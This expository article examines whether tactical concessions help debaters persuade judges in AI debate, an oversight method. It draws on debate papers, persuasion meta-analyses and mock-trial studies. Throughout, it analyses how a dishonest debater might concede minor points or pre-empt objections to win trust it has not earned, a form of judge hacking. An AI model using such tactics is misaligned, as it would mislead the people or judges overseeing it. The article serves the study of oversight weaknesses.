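# Strategic concession and two-sided arguments as credibility tactics in AI debate

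## What AI debate is and what it means to concede a point

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system whose answers the supervisor cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides which of them has the right answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit of the common practice of training AI systems on people's ratings of their outputs. That practice works when a person can recognise a good output, even one they could not have produced themselves, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. It stops working when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Debate rewards a second system, about as capable as the first, for finding the flaw.

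Machine learning researchers also use "debate" for a different practice, in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from judge-mediated debate, where the participants argue to a third party who must decide. Conceding a point as a tactic only makes sense in judge-mediated debate, because its purpose is to impress the judge.

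### The game and the hope behind it

In the simplest version of AI debate, two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Google DeepMind that samples the judge eight times. If six votes go to the system that proposed a solution, it receives a reward of 0.75 and its critic receives 0.25. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty to give the judge in advance, so two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent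 pair of lies.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice names Alaska and Bob names Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line of objection and reply until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. If Alice instead answers Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska and she has given up defending her own answer.

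The proposal rests on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, at equilibrium (the point where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy alone) both should tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter, and their test of it was small. Two programs looked at a handwritten digit and revealed pixels, one at a time, to a classifier that saw nothing else. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate over six pixels in which the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, accuracy fell to 74.4%, so the commitment accounted for about half of the gain. The pixels were always genuine, however, and a debater using language has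 far more room to mislead.

Results with language are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had AI systems debate little-known scientific and technological topics before human judges, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In *consultancy*, a comparison condition in which one expert argues for one answer with no opponent, accuracy barely changed (51.3% before, 48.8% after). With AI judges, the effect of debate ranged from significant gains to losses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) questions the central claim because human judges have biases that a debate protocol needs to allow for. Researchers call it *judge hacking* when a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Whether concession can be a form of judge hacking depends partly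 on how the debate's rules treat a debater who concedes.

### What the rules do to a debater who gives ground

Irving and colleagues did not want anyone to have to defend a falsehood. Their debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one, so a system that thinks its opponent is right can simply agree. They can also admit ignorance, and the judge should reward this if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. (Without that condition every debater would plead ignorance and the debate would be useless.)

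Once the argument starts, though, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. Competitive debate among people is nearly the opposite, since a team loses credit if it doesn't answer every point. Irving and colleagues need the one-flaw rule because it lets a short debate stand in for the enormous tree of arguments that could bear on a question. Taken strictly, the rule also makes volunteering an error a very bad idea, since it gives the opponent the one flaw it needs to win.

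Two further rules soften this. When an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, the judge can require debaters to state their confidence in each, and an opponent can then attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. A debater who claimed to be 60% sure of a date loses little if the date turns out to be wrong. The judge can also punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered.

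A debater can also concede a point by staying silent. In a game about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, each player may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice claims that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing it, so he concedes the point if he doesn't. Irving and colleagues also describe a debate variant with a new agent at every step, where the seventh Alice has no reason to defend a misstatement by the second. Agents could correct earlier statements without penalty, but the judge would have to score each statement separately, which may be much harder than scoring a whole debate.

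Later experiments changed these rules in ways that restrict what debaters can concede. Many assign each debater a side. Carro and colleagues told debaters, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) lets debaters revise their arguments, claims and sub-claims, but requires them to argue their main claim until the end. Even when a debater picks its own side, as in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), it must then keep to it. Carro and colleagues also required each debater to reason from a fixed general belief about the topic, because they worried that systems trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position and say the same thing in different words.

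All of these rules forbid giving up the assigned answer, and none of them clearly forbids conceding a smaller point. A debater assigned the false answer therefore can't do the honest thing and agree with its opponent, but it can still look fair by conceding details.

The basis of the verdict also changed. Kenton and colleagues' judge decides whether the final answer is correct and does not rule on the reasoning behind it. Admitting a mistake therefore does much less harm to a debater's case. Under the one-flaw rule, the admission could lose the debate immediately, whereas under final-answer judging it matters only as much as the mistake affects the answer.

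### The captain who turned back

In an invented example, a judge must say why a ship's captain turned back but cannot read the story. The true reason is a fuel shortage. One debater argues for that answer, and the other argues that the crew mutinied. The debater defending the correct answer is called the *honest debater* and the other the *dishonest debater*, whatever either of them intends. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses a similar set-up, in which the judge of a reading-comprehension debate has not read the text and is told to trust only quotations that a program has matched word for word against it.

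The mutiny debater's case depends on the mood of the crew. Its main claim is that by evening the men answered to the first mate. No single quotation from the story could prove or disprove that, so this judge can't check it.

In a *tactical concession*, a debater admits that a point against their side is true but still defends their conclusion. In *abandonment*, the debater gives up the assigned answer, either openly ("it was the fuel after all") or by hinting to the judge that it is wrong. If the mutiny debater says "I misdated the storm", that is a *cheap concession*, because the storm has hardly any bearing on why the captain turned back. If the debater instead says "the fuel gauge was near empty that morning", that is a *costly concession*, because the fact counts against the mutiny and in favour of the rival answer.

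Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, supply a way to state the difference exactly. Suppose a debate about whether an answer $X$ is true, in which the facts are independent of one another once the truth about $X$ is fixed. The strength of a fact $e$ as evidence is then

$$\text{ev}(e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid X \text{ is true})}{P(e \mid X \text{ is false})}$$

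The fraction is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A judge starts with some odds on $X$ and reaches its verdict by adding the strength of each fact it hears to the logarithm of those odds. If $X$ is the mutiny hypothesis, the date of the storm has a strength near zero and the empty gauge has a clearly negative strength.

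In this model neither admission helps. Each debater's best strategy is to present the strongest facts on its own side, and irrelevant ones only when those run out. The mutiny debater would never mention the gauge, and would mention the storm only as filler. But this result assumes that the judge takes each fact at face value, as if nobody had selected it. Real judges may also consider what mentioning the storm suggests about the speaker. That judgment is part of the speaker's *credibility*, and if a concession helps, it has to do so by affecting credibility, which means how expert and trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be, as distinct from whether the audience agrees.

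Terms from persuasion research fit the captain example only in part. A *one-sided message* gives only the arguments for its conclusion. A *refutational two-sided message* states opposing arguments and rebuts them, which a quiz item in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) describes as acknowledging "the opposing view's valid points before refuting them". A *nonrefutational two-sided message* mentions opposing arguments without rebutting them. The mutiny debater's message is refutational if it grants that the gauge was near empty and adds that a fuel depot lay half a day ahead, and nonrefutational if it grants the gauge reading and moves on to the crew. In experiments, the two kinds are not equally persuasive. The storm doesn't fit either description well, because the wrong date is the speaker's own mistake and correcting it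 gives the judge no argument for the fuel shortage.

### Why plain rewriting leaves the concession in place

One defence against judges being swayed by how a debater speaks is *style normalization*, which rewrites both debaters' speeches into one plain style so that the judge sees only their claims and reasons. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a bias towards formatting in AI models that were grading answers, not debates. Four of five models chose formatted text over plain prose with identical content in 73% to 97% of a small set of pairs, while two human annotators chose it in 57% of the same pairs on average. A simpler alternative is to instruct the judge to disregard presentation, as the prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) does, but this works only if the judge can follow the instruction.

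Here is what normalization does to the two versions of the mutiny debater's speech.

| Version | As the debater wrote it | After style normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap concession | "I owe you a correction, and I'd rather you heard it from me: I misdated the storm. It struck on the third night, not the second. My opponent was right about that. What I'm telling you about the crew is another matter. By evening they answered to the mate, and the captain turned back because the ship was no longer his to command." | The debater misdated the storm, which struck on the third night and not the second. By evening the crew answered to the mate. The captain turned back because he had lost command. |
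| Costly concession | "I won't hide a fact that hurts me: the fuel gauge was near empty that morning. You should weigh it. But look at the men. By evening they answered to the mate, and the captain turned back because the ship was no longer his to command." | The fuel gauge was near empty that morning. By evening the crew answered to the mate. The captain turned back because he had lost command. |

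The rewriting removes the show of candour ("I'd rather you heard it from me", "I won't hide a fact that hurts me") but rightly leaves the admissions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias using rewrites that preserve an answer's factual content and logical structure. An unbiased judge should give the same score, on average, before and after such a rewrite. Deleting the debater's claim about the gauge would change the factual content, so a style rewrite should not do it. *Argument Collapse* (2026), which compares long-form arguments by people and by language models, likewise treats concession as a move in the argument, alongside support, rebuttal and proposal. After a concession, the human writers went back to supporting their case 47.1% of the time and the models 40.6%. The captain speeches follow the same sequence of concession and then support.

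The concession about the gauge survives any faithful summary because it is a fact about the ship. The storm correction is less robust because it is partly a fact about the debater. A rewriter that merged all of a debater's turns into one list of claims could give the right date and omit the admission that the debater had earlier given a wrong one. Whether to keep that admission is a design decision, and arguably a hard one, because the judge may have good reason to know that a debater got something wrong.

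It is also unclear how much of a judge's response normalization could remove. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI advocates argued legal cases before AI judges, and in some trials the advocates received the arguments from the original case. In 14 of 20 set-ups, the judges were less persuadable when the advocates had those arguments, which may mean that judges respond to the substance of arguments as well as the rhetoric. The differences were generally small, and none was statistically significant.

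After normalization, then, the judge still reads a true statement that the speaker had some reason not to make. This is awkward for the theory of debate, because its central claim is about lies. The fuel debater has no lie to refute, because the other side really did misdate the storm. But the judge's private inference from "this debater owns up to mistakes" to "this debater is probably right about the crew" may be false. The fuel debater can try to block it by arguing that the date of the storm is irrelevant, and can ask the judge to punish the admission as misleading, but that is a harder case to make than exposing a falsehood. The fuel debater can also concede something, such as that the crew had quarrelled with the captain that week. If both sides gain equally from conceding, the judge ends up no worse off, so the tactic threatens debate only to the extent that it helps the dishonest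 debater more.

The question is whether conceding a point can make a judge trust the debater's other, uncheckable claims enough to outweigh the harm the admitted fact does to the debater's case. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by comparing otherwise identical AI debates with and without concessions. Most of the relevant evidence is about people persuading other people, and it applies to AI debate by analogy.

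## Experiments on one-sided and two-sided messages

In early 1945 the US Army learned that soldiers' hopes of an early end to the war were hurting morale, and it ordered programmes stressing how much fighting remained. Producers of such programmes often disagreed about whether to include opposing arguments. Some thought that raising them would only create doubt, while others thought that omitting them was unfair and that soldiers who already disagreed would spend the programme rehearsing their objections. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, of the War Department's Research Branch, ran an experiment to test this. Schramm (1960), in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, reprints their account.

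Their experiment began decades of research on two-sided messages. This research applies to AI debate only by analogy, and its speakers usually had no opponent. It is still probably the largest body of experiments on whether speakers gain by admitting points against their own case.

### Soldiers and the length of the war with Japan

The researchers used two versions of a radio programme. In both, a commentator concluded that defeating Japan would take at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided version lasted about fifteen minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the large part of its army that American troops had not yet fought, and the determination of its people. The two-sided version included the same material plus four minutes on facts that suggested a short war, such as American naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. The commentator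 mentioned each of these facts where it was relevant and didn't dispute it, but maintained that the war would be long anyway. In debate terms, these are concessions that weaken the speaker's own case.

In the first week of April 1945, men in eight training companies filled in an anonymous questionnaire that they took for a general War Department survey. The following week, one platoon from each company heard the one-sided version, another heard the two-sided version, and a third heard neither. All of them then answered some of the same questions again, on a form presented as being about their orientation meetings. The researchers matched the two questionnaires using details such as date of birth, which left 625 men.

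If a man's estimate of the length of the war moved by half a year or more, they counted it as a change. They then calculated

$$\text{net effect} = (L_{p} - S_{p}) - (L_{c} - S_{c})$$

where $L$ and $S$ are the percentages of men whose estimates became longer and shorter, $p$ stands for the men who heard a programme and $c$ for those who heard none. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of a week's war news, and of men who simply answered the same question differently the second time.

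The one-sided version worked better on men who already expected the war to last two years or more, while the two-sided version worked better on men who had expected a shorter war. A 1949 summary published by the Social Science Research Council also reports results by intellectual ability, which the Army researchers measured by test scores or years of schooling. The two-sided version did better among the more able men, whatever they had believed beforehand. It did worst among less able men who already agreed with the commentator, and may even have put some of them off. These results favor giving both sides to a hostile or educated audience and one side to a friendly and less educated one.

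The experiment was small for the amount of advice drawn from it. Each version had 214 listeners, so dividing them by initial opinion and again by education leaves groups of about fifty. The researchers also assigned whole platoons rather than individuals, so only eight platoons heard each version. They decided against repeating the experiment at another camp because the war was changing too quickly.

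### When a reply follows

The soldiers gave their opinions as soon as the programme ended, but a debater's audience also hears from the opponent. In an experiment published in 1953, Lumsdaine and Janis tested how well each kind of message holds up after a reply. High-school students heard a one-sided or a two-sided argument that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. About a week later, some of them heard the opposite case. Among students who heard no reply, the two versions did about equally well. Among those who did, the effect of the one-sided version nearly vanished, while most of the effect of the two-sided version survived. Lumsdaine and Janis suggested that the two-sided version had given listeners a reason in advance to discount the opposing arguments, as an inoculation prepares the body for a disease.

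The psychologist McGuire took up this comparison in the early 1960s. A vaccine can contain a weakened germ, and the equivalent in persuasion is a counterargument strong enough to rouse a person's defences but too weak to overcome them. McGuire (1961) worked with what he called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people seldom hear them questioned. He reasoned that people avoid challenges to their beliefs, and that they have avoided challenges to truisms so successfully that they have no defences ready. He distinguished a supportive defence, which gives arguments for the belief, from a refutational defence, which states arguments against the belief and answers them. He predicted that the supportive defence would do little alone but would help appreciably when combined with the refutational one. In a companion study, Papageorgis and McGuire found that people who had read refuted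 counterarguments held on to a belief better when it was later attacked, even with arguments they hadn't read before.

For a debater with a false answer, inoculation may help more than looking fair. If the mutiny debater concedes the gauge reading in its opening speech and mentions the fuel depot, the judge already has an answer when the opponent brings up the gauge. This can work even if the depot matters little, as long as the judge can't tell.

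The effect may be weaker in a debate, though, because McGuire's method protects a belief that people already hold, while a debate judge often starts with no opinion. Lumsdaine and Janis's experiment is closer to a debate in this respect, since their students acquired the opinion from the message. An inoculating speaker also chooses how strongly to state the other side's arguments, but in a debate the other side can restate them at full strength and complain that the first version was a caricature.

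### The averages, and the part that refutation plays

By the late 1980s there were enough experiments for meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies statistically. A 1987 meta-analysis by Jackson and Allen ranked refutational two-sided messages as the most persuasive, one-sided messages next and nonrefutational two-sided messages last. Allen and colleagues tested this ranking in a new experiment, *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990), and found it consistent across 17 messages. The number of messages matters because with a single pair, like the Army's two programmes, it's hard to tell whether listeners responded to the opposing arguments or to something peculiar to that script, such as its extra four minutes. Allen's *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* (1991) found the same ranking.

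O'Keefe, a communication researcher, published a larger review in 1999. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives that review's averages separately for refutational and nonrefutational messages. The effect sizes are correlations ($r$). Zero means that the two kinds of message were equally persuasive, and a positive number means that the two-sided message was more persuasive. If half of all listeners end up agreeing with the speaker, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54% of those who heard the two-sided message agree, against 46% of those who heard the one-sided message.

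| Comparison | Studies | Average $r$ | Agreement, first message against second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational two-sided against one-sided | 42 | 0.08 | 54% against 46% |
| Nonrefutational two-sided against one-sided | 65 | −0.05 | 47.5% against 52.5% |
| All two-sided against one-sided | 107 | −0.002 | 50% against 50% |

The last row comes from *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021), which reanalyzed the same body of studies, with 20,111 participants. The gain from refuting opposing arguments and the loss from mentioning them without refuting them cancel almost exactly, so there is no useful general answer to whether two-sided messages persuade better than one-sided ones.

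Later reviews gave little support to the Army's findings about audiences. Allen's 1991 meta-analysis tested a prediction from the elaboration likelihood model, which holds that people with a reason to think hard about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's apparent expertise. Allen took the model to imply that the effect of a two-sided message would depend on whether the audience already favoured the speaker's view. The pooled results were inconsistent with this. O'Keefe's review also found that the effect did not dependably vary with the audience's initial opinion or education. It varied with whether the message refuted the opposing arguments and whether it was an advertisement.

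None of these averages estimates the effect of a concession, however. The mutiny debater could refute the opposing argument by denying that the gauge was near empty, or by granting that it was and arguing that a depot was close. Both count as refutation, but only the second is a concession, so the figure of 0.08 mixes speakers who concede a point with speakers who don't. The figure of −0.05 is probably a better guide to a damaging concession that the debater leaves unanswered, and it suggests that such a concession does slightly more harm than good. The sidedness experiments offer little guidance on minor concessions like the storm correction, which fit neither category but would be the most attractive kind to a debater trying to look fair.

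### Gaining credibility without persuading

An audience can think better of a speaker without accepting the speaker's conclusion, so the −0.05 does not show that audiences dislike candour. In O'Keefe's review, advertisements that mentioned a drawback without refuting it made the advertiser more credible than one-sided advertisements did, but they were not more persuasive.

Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising research was more favourable. Two-sided advertisements made the source more credible, reduced consumers' negative thoughts, and improved brand attitudes and purchase intentions. O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded this meta-analysis from their review because it included multiple results from the same participants, which overstates the amount of evidence. The two reviews agree about credibility, but it is less clear how much the gain in credibility increases persuasion.

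One explanation of the credibility gain is attribution, the process by which listeners infer why a speaker is saying something. If an advertisement only praises a car, the wish to sell cars explains all of it. If it also says that the boot is small, the wish to sell doesn't explain that, and the reader may conclude that the advertiser is reporting the facts. By the same reasoning, a bare admission should work best, because it serves the speaker least. This fits the credibility results in advertising but fits the persuasion results badly, since bare admissions are the ones that backfire.

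Another explanation is that someone who hears a one-sided case may think of what it left out and hold that against it. A speaker who raises an objection and answers it leaves the listener with less to object to. This explains why refutation matters and fits the experiments on later replies. If this were the full explanation, though, two-sided messages should be especially effective with people who have objections ready, such as those who disagree at the start or know the subject well. The Army researchers found that pattern, but it did not appear in the later meta-analyses.

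The two explanations work better together if we add that a speaker who mentions an opposing fact also informs the audience of it, and that the fact counts against the speaker's conclusion. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* describes such an advocate as someone who "as much as offers reasons to oppose the advocated view". A concession can therefore raise the speaker's credibility while weakening the case, and refutation limits the damage. This would explain how an experiment can find a gain in credibility but no change in persuasion.

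Advertising differs from other persuasion, perhaps because shoppers are suspicious of advertisers from the start, which leaves more credibility to gain, and because advertisers can choose which flaw to admit. Crowley and Hoyer (1994) offers a framework for deciding how much negative information to include, where to place it and which attributes to play down. Refutation seems to matter most when the flaw concerns something the buyer cares about. A flaw can also imply a virtue, as when a restaurant admits to having only six tables and readers imagine somewhere cosy.

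In this respect, AI debate looks more like advertising than like a public health campaign. The judge knows that each debater is trying to win and, when the rules assign the debaters opposing answers, that at least one of them is wrong. The judge therefore has reason to be suspicious, and a debater has room to gain if a concession reduces that suspicion. Like an advertiser, a debater can choose to concede something unimportant. Unlike an advertisement, though, its argument appears alongside a rival's reply, which can point out that the concession is unimportant.

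### Small effects that vary from case to case

Even clear averages are little help in predicting the next case. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices a persuader might face, such as whether to tell a story, use humour or frighten the audience. The median of the 30 average effects was a correlation of about 0.10. The choice between one-sided and two-sided messages had the smallest average effect.

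They were at least as interested in consistency. For each choice they calculated a *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect should fall in 95% of similar new studies. The more familiar confidence interval shows how precisely researchers have located the average. For two-sided messages, the average lies between −0.035 and 0.030, very close to zero, but the prediction interval runs from −0.277 to 0.273. In the terms of the table above, a new study could plausibly find 64% agreement with the two-sided message and 36% with the one-sided, or the reverse.

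O'Keefe and Hoeken recalculated the effects under one condition at a time, and then two, to test whether the right conditions would yield a large and reliable gain. Even in the most favourable conditions, the average correlation typically rose by only 0.06 or 0.07, and nearly all the prediction intervals still included both gains and losses.

Only two of the 30 choices had a prediction interval entirely above zero. One was a sales technique in which the seller briefly confuses the customer and then calls the offer a good one. The other was giving more evidence instead of less, with an average correlation of 0.225 and an interval from 0.040 to 0.395. For a persuader with a limited number of words, adding another piece of evidence looks much safer than making an admission. This ought to favour the honest debater, who will usually have more evidence to give.

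O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that their figures compare one form of a message with another. If a one-sided and a two-sided message are both very persuasive, the difference between them can be zero, so a small relative effect doesn't mean that the messages fail to persuade.

Two-sided messages could help AI debaters even though their effects are unreliable. A public health agency that has to choose a leaflet in advance gets roughly the average effect, but an AI system that argues thousands of times before the same judge model could learn which admissions persuade that judge and stop making the others. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread O'Keefe and Hoeken found, a two-sided message has an advantage of more than 0.10 in roughly a quarter of settings, and a debater that could recognise those settings would do considerably better than the average suggests. The persuasion experiments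 can't show whether training gives debaters this ability.

### Openness and the order of arguments

Later experiments by Xu and Petty, published in 2022 and 2024, looked at readers with strong convictions, who are the hardest to persuade. Their messages acknowledged the reader's own position before or after arguing against it. Readers with strong attitudes, including moral ones, reported being more open to the opposing view than readers of one-sided messages did, but their attitudes did not change more. Xu and Petty regard openness as an important step towards changing one's mind, and they may be right. But a debate judge has to give a verdict, so a concession that makes the judge more willing to listen but no more likely to agree doesn't help the debater win.

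Xu and Petty also found that the acknowledgement worked better at the end of the message than at the beginning. Three recent experiments with 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy suggest the opposite, and show that such order effects are fragile. The participants read about individual studies in which homeopathy had seemed to work, and about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. Some read the favourable studies first and others the consensus first. Between the two texts, the researchers asked how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy.

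Across the three experiments, with that question in the middle, people who read the favourable studies first were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to give up their belief than people who read the consensus first. The researchers argue that people who have just called a field trustworthy find it awkward to dismiss its overall conclusion. When they removed the question for some participants in the third experiment, the advantage disappeared. Part of the original difference also arose because people who read the consensus first were unusually unlikely to give up their belief. They tended to rate the research as less trustworthy, which gave them a reason to keep their belief.

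Asking the judge halfway through a debate how much it trusts each debater could change the verdict if judges then try to be consistent with their ratings. In that case, a debater who had just made a disarming admission would benefit from being rated at that moment.

The third experiment also included a group who read only the consensus. They changed their minds most often, and three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse. Here the writers were defending the correct answer, and mentioning the opposing evidence made their message less persuasive, or at best no more persuasive.

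### What an opponent and a right answer would change

In most of these experiments, a speaker who leaves out an awkward fact can hope that the audience never learns it, but in a debate the opponent will probably bring it up. An admission therefore does a debater less harm than the experiments imply, since the judge would have heard the fact anyway, and raising it first may earn the debater some credibility. Mock trials in which lawyers disclosed their own weak points before the other side could are a closer test of this. But an opponent can also use an admission as evidence ("even my opponent accepts that the gauge was near empty"), whereas no one replies to a leaflet or a radio programme in this way. Arguments between people on online forums, where such replies are normal, therefore usefully complement the laboratory experiments.

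Persuasion researchers measure whether people moved towards the speaker's conclusion, but seldom whether that conclusion was true. Many of their topics, such as whether to buy a product, have no correct answer in the way a debate question does. An average over all speakers therefore can't show whether concession helps dishonest debaters more than honest ones.

The Army experiment is an accidental exception, because the correct answer to its question soon became known. Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after victory in Europe, not two years. The commentator had defended the wrong answer in good faith, and the facts he conceded about the American navy and Japanese shipping had pointed towards the right one. (The atomic bomb, which he couldn't have known about, helped to end the war sooner.) Among soldiers who had expected a short war, the version with the concessions did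 more to persuade them that the war would be long. Nobody made a matching programme that argued for a short war and conceded the strength of the Japanese army, so it is unknown whether concessions would have helped the correct answer even more.

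## Mock trials in which lawyers disclosed their own weak points

A lawyer who knows the other side has a damaging fact can wait for it to come out or reveal it first. Lawyers call revealing it first *stealing thunder*, and psychologists have tested the tactic on mock juries since the early 1990s. Of the settings persuasion researchers have studied closely, the mock trial is probably the nearest to AI debate, because an opponent is present and a third party decides. It is only an analogy, since the jurors were people, mostly students, and no AI system took part.

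Trial lawyers disagree about the tactic. Its supporters say that candour makes a lawyer look honest, and that whoever mentions a fact first gets to explain it. Its critics appeal to *sponsorship theory*, which Stanchi (2008) explains in *Playing with Fire*, a review of the research for lawyers. The theory is that jurors assume a lawyer presents the best case available, so they conclude that any bad fact in it must be important. If a woman suing for discrimination was once fired from another job, her lawyer should therefore let the defence bring that up, and then tell the jury that it is irrelevant.

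### What the jurors decided

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, ran two experiments. In the first, 257 students read or heard an assault trial in which the defendant had earlier convictions for the same crime. Either nobody mentioned the convictions, the prosecutor revealed them, or the defence lawyer revealed them before the prosecutor did. Students were most inclined to think the defendant guilty when the prosecutor revealed the convictions, less so when the defence lawyer revealed them first, and least when nobody mentioned them. They found the defendant only marginally more credible when the defence lawyer revealed the convictions first than when the prosecutor revealed them.

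Stanchi points out a serious flaw in this experiment. When the defence lawyer disclosed the convictions, the lawyer also argued that they had no bearing on guilt, and the judge repeated this in the instructions to the jury. The judge's support may explain some or all of the benefit.

The second experiment was fairer. In it, 148 students heard a lawsuit over a shipyard worker who had died of lung cancer after exposure to asbestos. The plaintiff's expert relied on medical records to blame the asbestos, but in an earlier trial he had testified that this use of medical records was not scientifically valid. In one version the defence lawyer raised the earlier testimony, in another the expert raised it himself, and in a third nobody did. The expert gave the same rather feeble answer whoever raised it, that an expert could testify for both sides of such a controversial issue.

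The plaintiff won 65% of the verdicts when the expert disclosed the testimony, 58% when nobody mentioned it and 43% when the defence lawyer revealed it. If the students were spread evenly, each version had about 49 listeners, so the 22-point gap between disclosure by the expert and by the defence lawyer is about eleven people. The seven-point gap between disclosure by the expert and no mention is three or four people, far too few to show that admitting a weakness works better than not having one. Students also found the expert less credible when the defence lawyer revealed the testimony than in the other two versions. The three groups did not differ significantly on whether asbestos had caused the cancer, although the expert was there to prove that it had.

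Neither experiment gives much evidence about the lawyers' own credibility. Rice and Leggett tested that in 1993, using opening statements from a lawsuit against a carmaker over a fatal crash. The driver had been drinking. When the plaintiff's lawyer raised this first and argued that the driver had been under the legal limit, jurors rated the lawyer as more honest and effective than when the lawyer ignored it. They also rated the defence lawyer as less honest and more nervous, although the defence gave the same statement in both versions. In a zero-sum debate, lowering the judge's opinion of the opponent helps a debater as much as raising the judge's opinion of the debater.

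Klonoff and Colby, who developed sponsorship theory, object that experiments like this compare a lawyer who discloses a damaging fact with one who never responds when the other side raises it, which few real lawyers would do. The objection doesn't apply to the asbestos case, where the expert responded whether or not the fact had been disclosed first.

### Credibility, changed meaning and old news

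Williams and colleagues thought that disclosure worked by raising credibility, and they supported this with a path analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Ten years later, *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) tested this explanation against others.

The mock jurors read the transcript of a trial over a head-on collision. The prosecution argued that the defendant had been speeding and had crossed into the other lane, and the defence blamed the victim's death on slow emergency services. The damaging fact was that the defendant had been drinking at a party beforehand. In one version of the transcript nobody mentioned this, and in another the prosecutor brought it out in cross-examination. In the other two the defendant volunteered it, either without explanation or with the excuse that they had felt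 able to drive.

Jurors were again most inclined to convict when the prosecutor revealed the drinking and least inclined when nobody did. Admitting it without an excuse led to significantly fewer guilty findings than the prosecutor's revelation. Admitting it with an excuse also led to fewer, but the difference was not significant. Only the admission with an excuse made the defendant more credible. This suggests that credibility is not the whole explanation, because the more credible defendant gained less from the admission.

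Stanchi sees a contradiction between the success of the bare admission in the mock trials and the experiments on two-sided messages, where unanswered admissions slightly reduced persuasion. But those experiments compared the admission with a message that left the fact out, while the mock trials compared it with hearing the fact from the prosecutor. The bare admission also hurt the defendant when compared with a trial in which the fact never came up.

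Another explanation is that disclosure makes the damaging fact old news, so it has less force when the opponent repeats it. Dolnik and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with the same collision. After the defendant's admission, the prosecutor repeated the fact in one version and ignored it in another. The admission reduced guilty findings in both versions, with no significant difference between them, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on the fact being old news when the prosecutor repeats it.

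The best-supported explanation was that jurors change the meaning of the admitted fact. They expect a defendant to say things that help the defence, so an admission puzzles them, and they make sense of it by deciding that the fact can't be very bad. Sponsorship theory also holds that admissions puzzle jurors, but predicts that they will decide the fact is very important. Jurors who heard the damaging evidence from the defendant did rate it as weaker and less harmful than jurors who heard it from the prosecutor, whether it concerned the drinking, the speeding or forensic evidence that the car had crossed the road. But the researchers could not tell whether jurors reinterpreted the evidence before reaching a verdict or afterwards, to justify it.

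Changed meaning is therefore the best supported of the three explanations, though credibility may still play a part. *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information* (Kotowski, 2004) criticises how both papers measured credibility. The 1993 scale combined ratings of how trustworthy, prepared and convincing the speaker was. A juror who has already sided with the plaintiff will tend to call the plaintiff's expert convincing, so the scale may partly measure the verdict it is supposed to explain.

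### When the opponent tells the jury about the tactic

In the version of the second collision experiment most relevant to AI debate, the defendant admitted drinking and offered no excuse. In cross-examination, the prosecutor then accused the defendant of trying to manipulate the jury by revealing damaging information first. Dolnik and colleagues report that the tactic was "no longer effective". Guilty findings did not differ significantly from those in the version where the prosecutor revealed the drinking.

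The study's explanation is that jurors who learned that someone had used a tactic on them corrected for its influence. Stanchi mentions another possibility, reactance, which is the backlash people feel when they think someone is manipulating them. In a debate, a judge who corrects for a tactic tries to return to the verdict they would otherwise have given, while a judge who reacts against it may also punish the debater. Correction seems the better description because the verdicts ended up close to where they would have been if the prosecutor had revealed the fact, but one experiment can't settle this.

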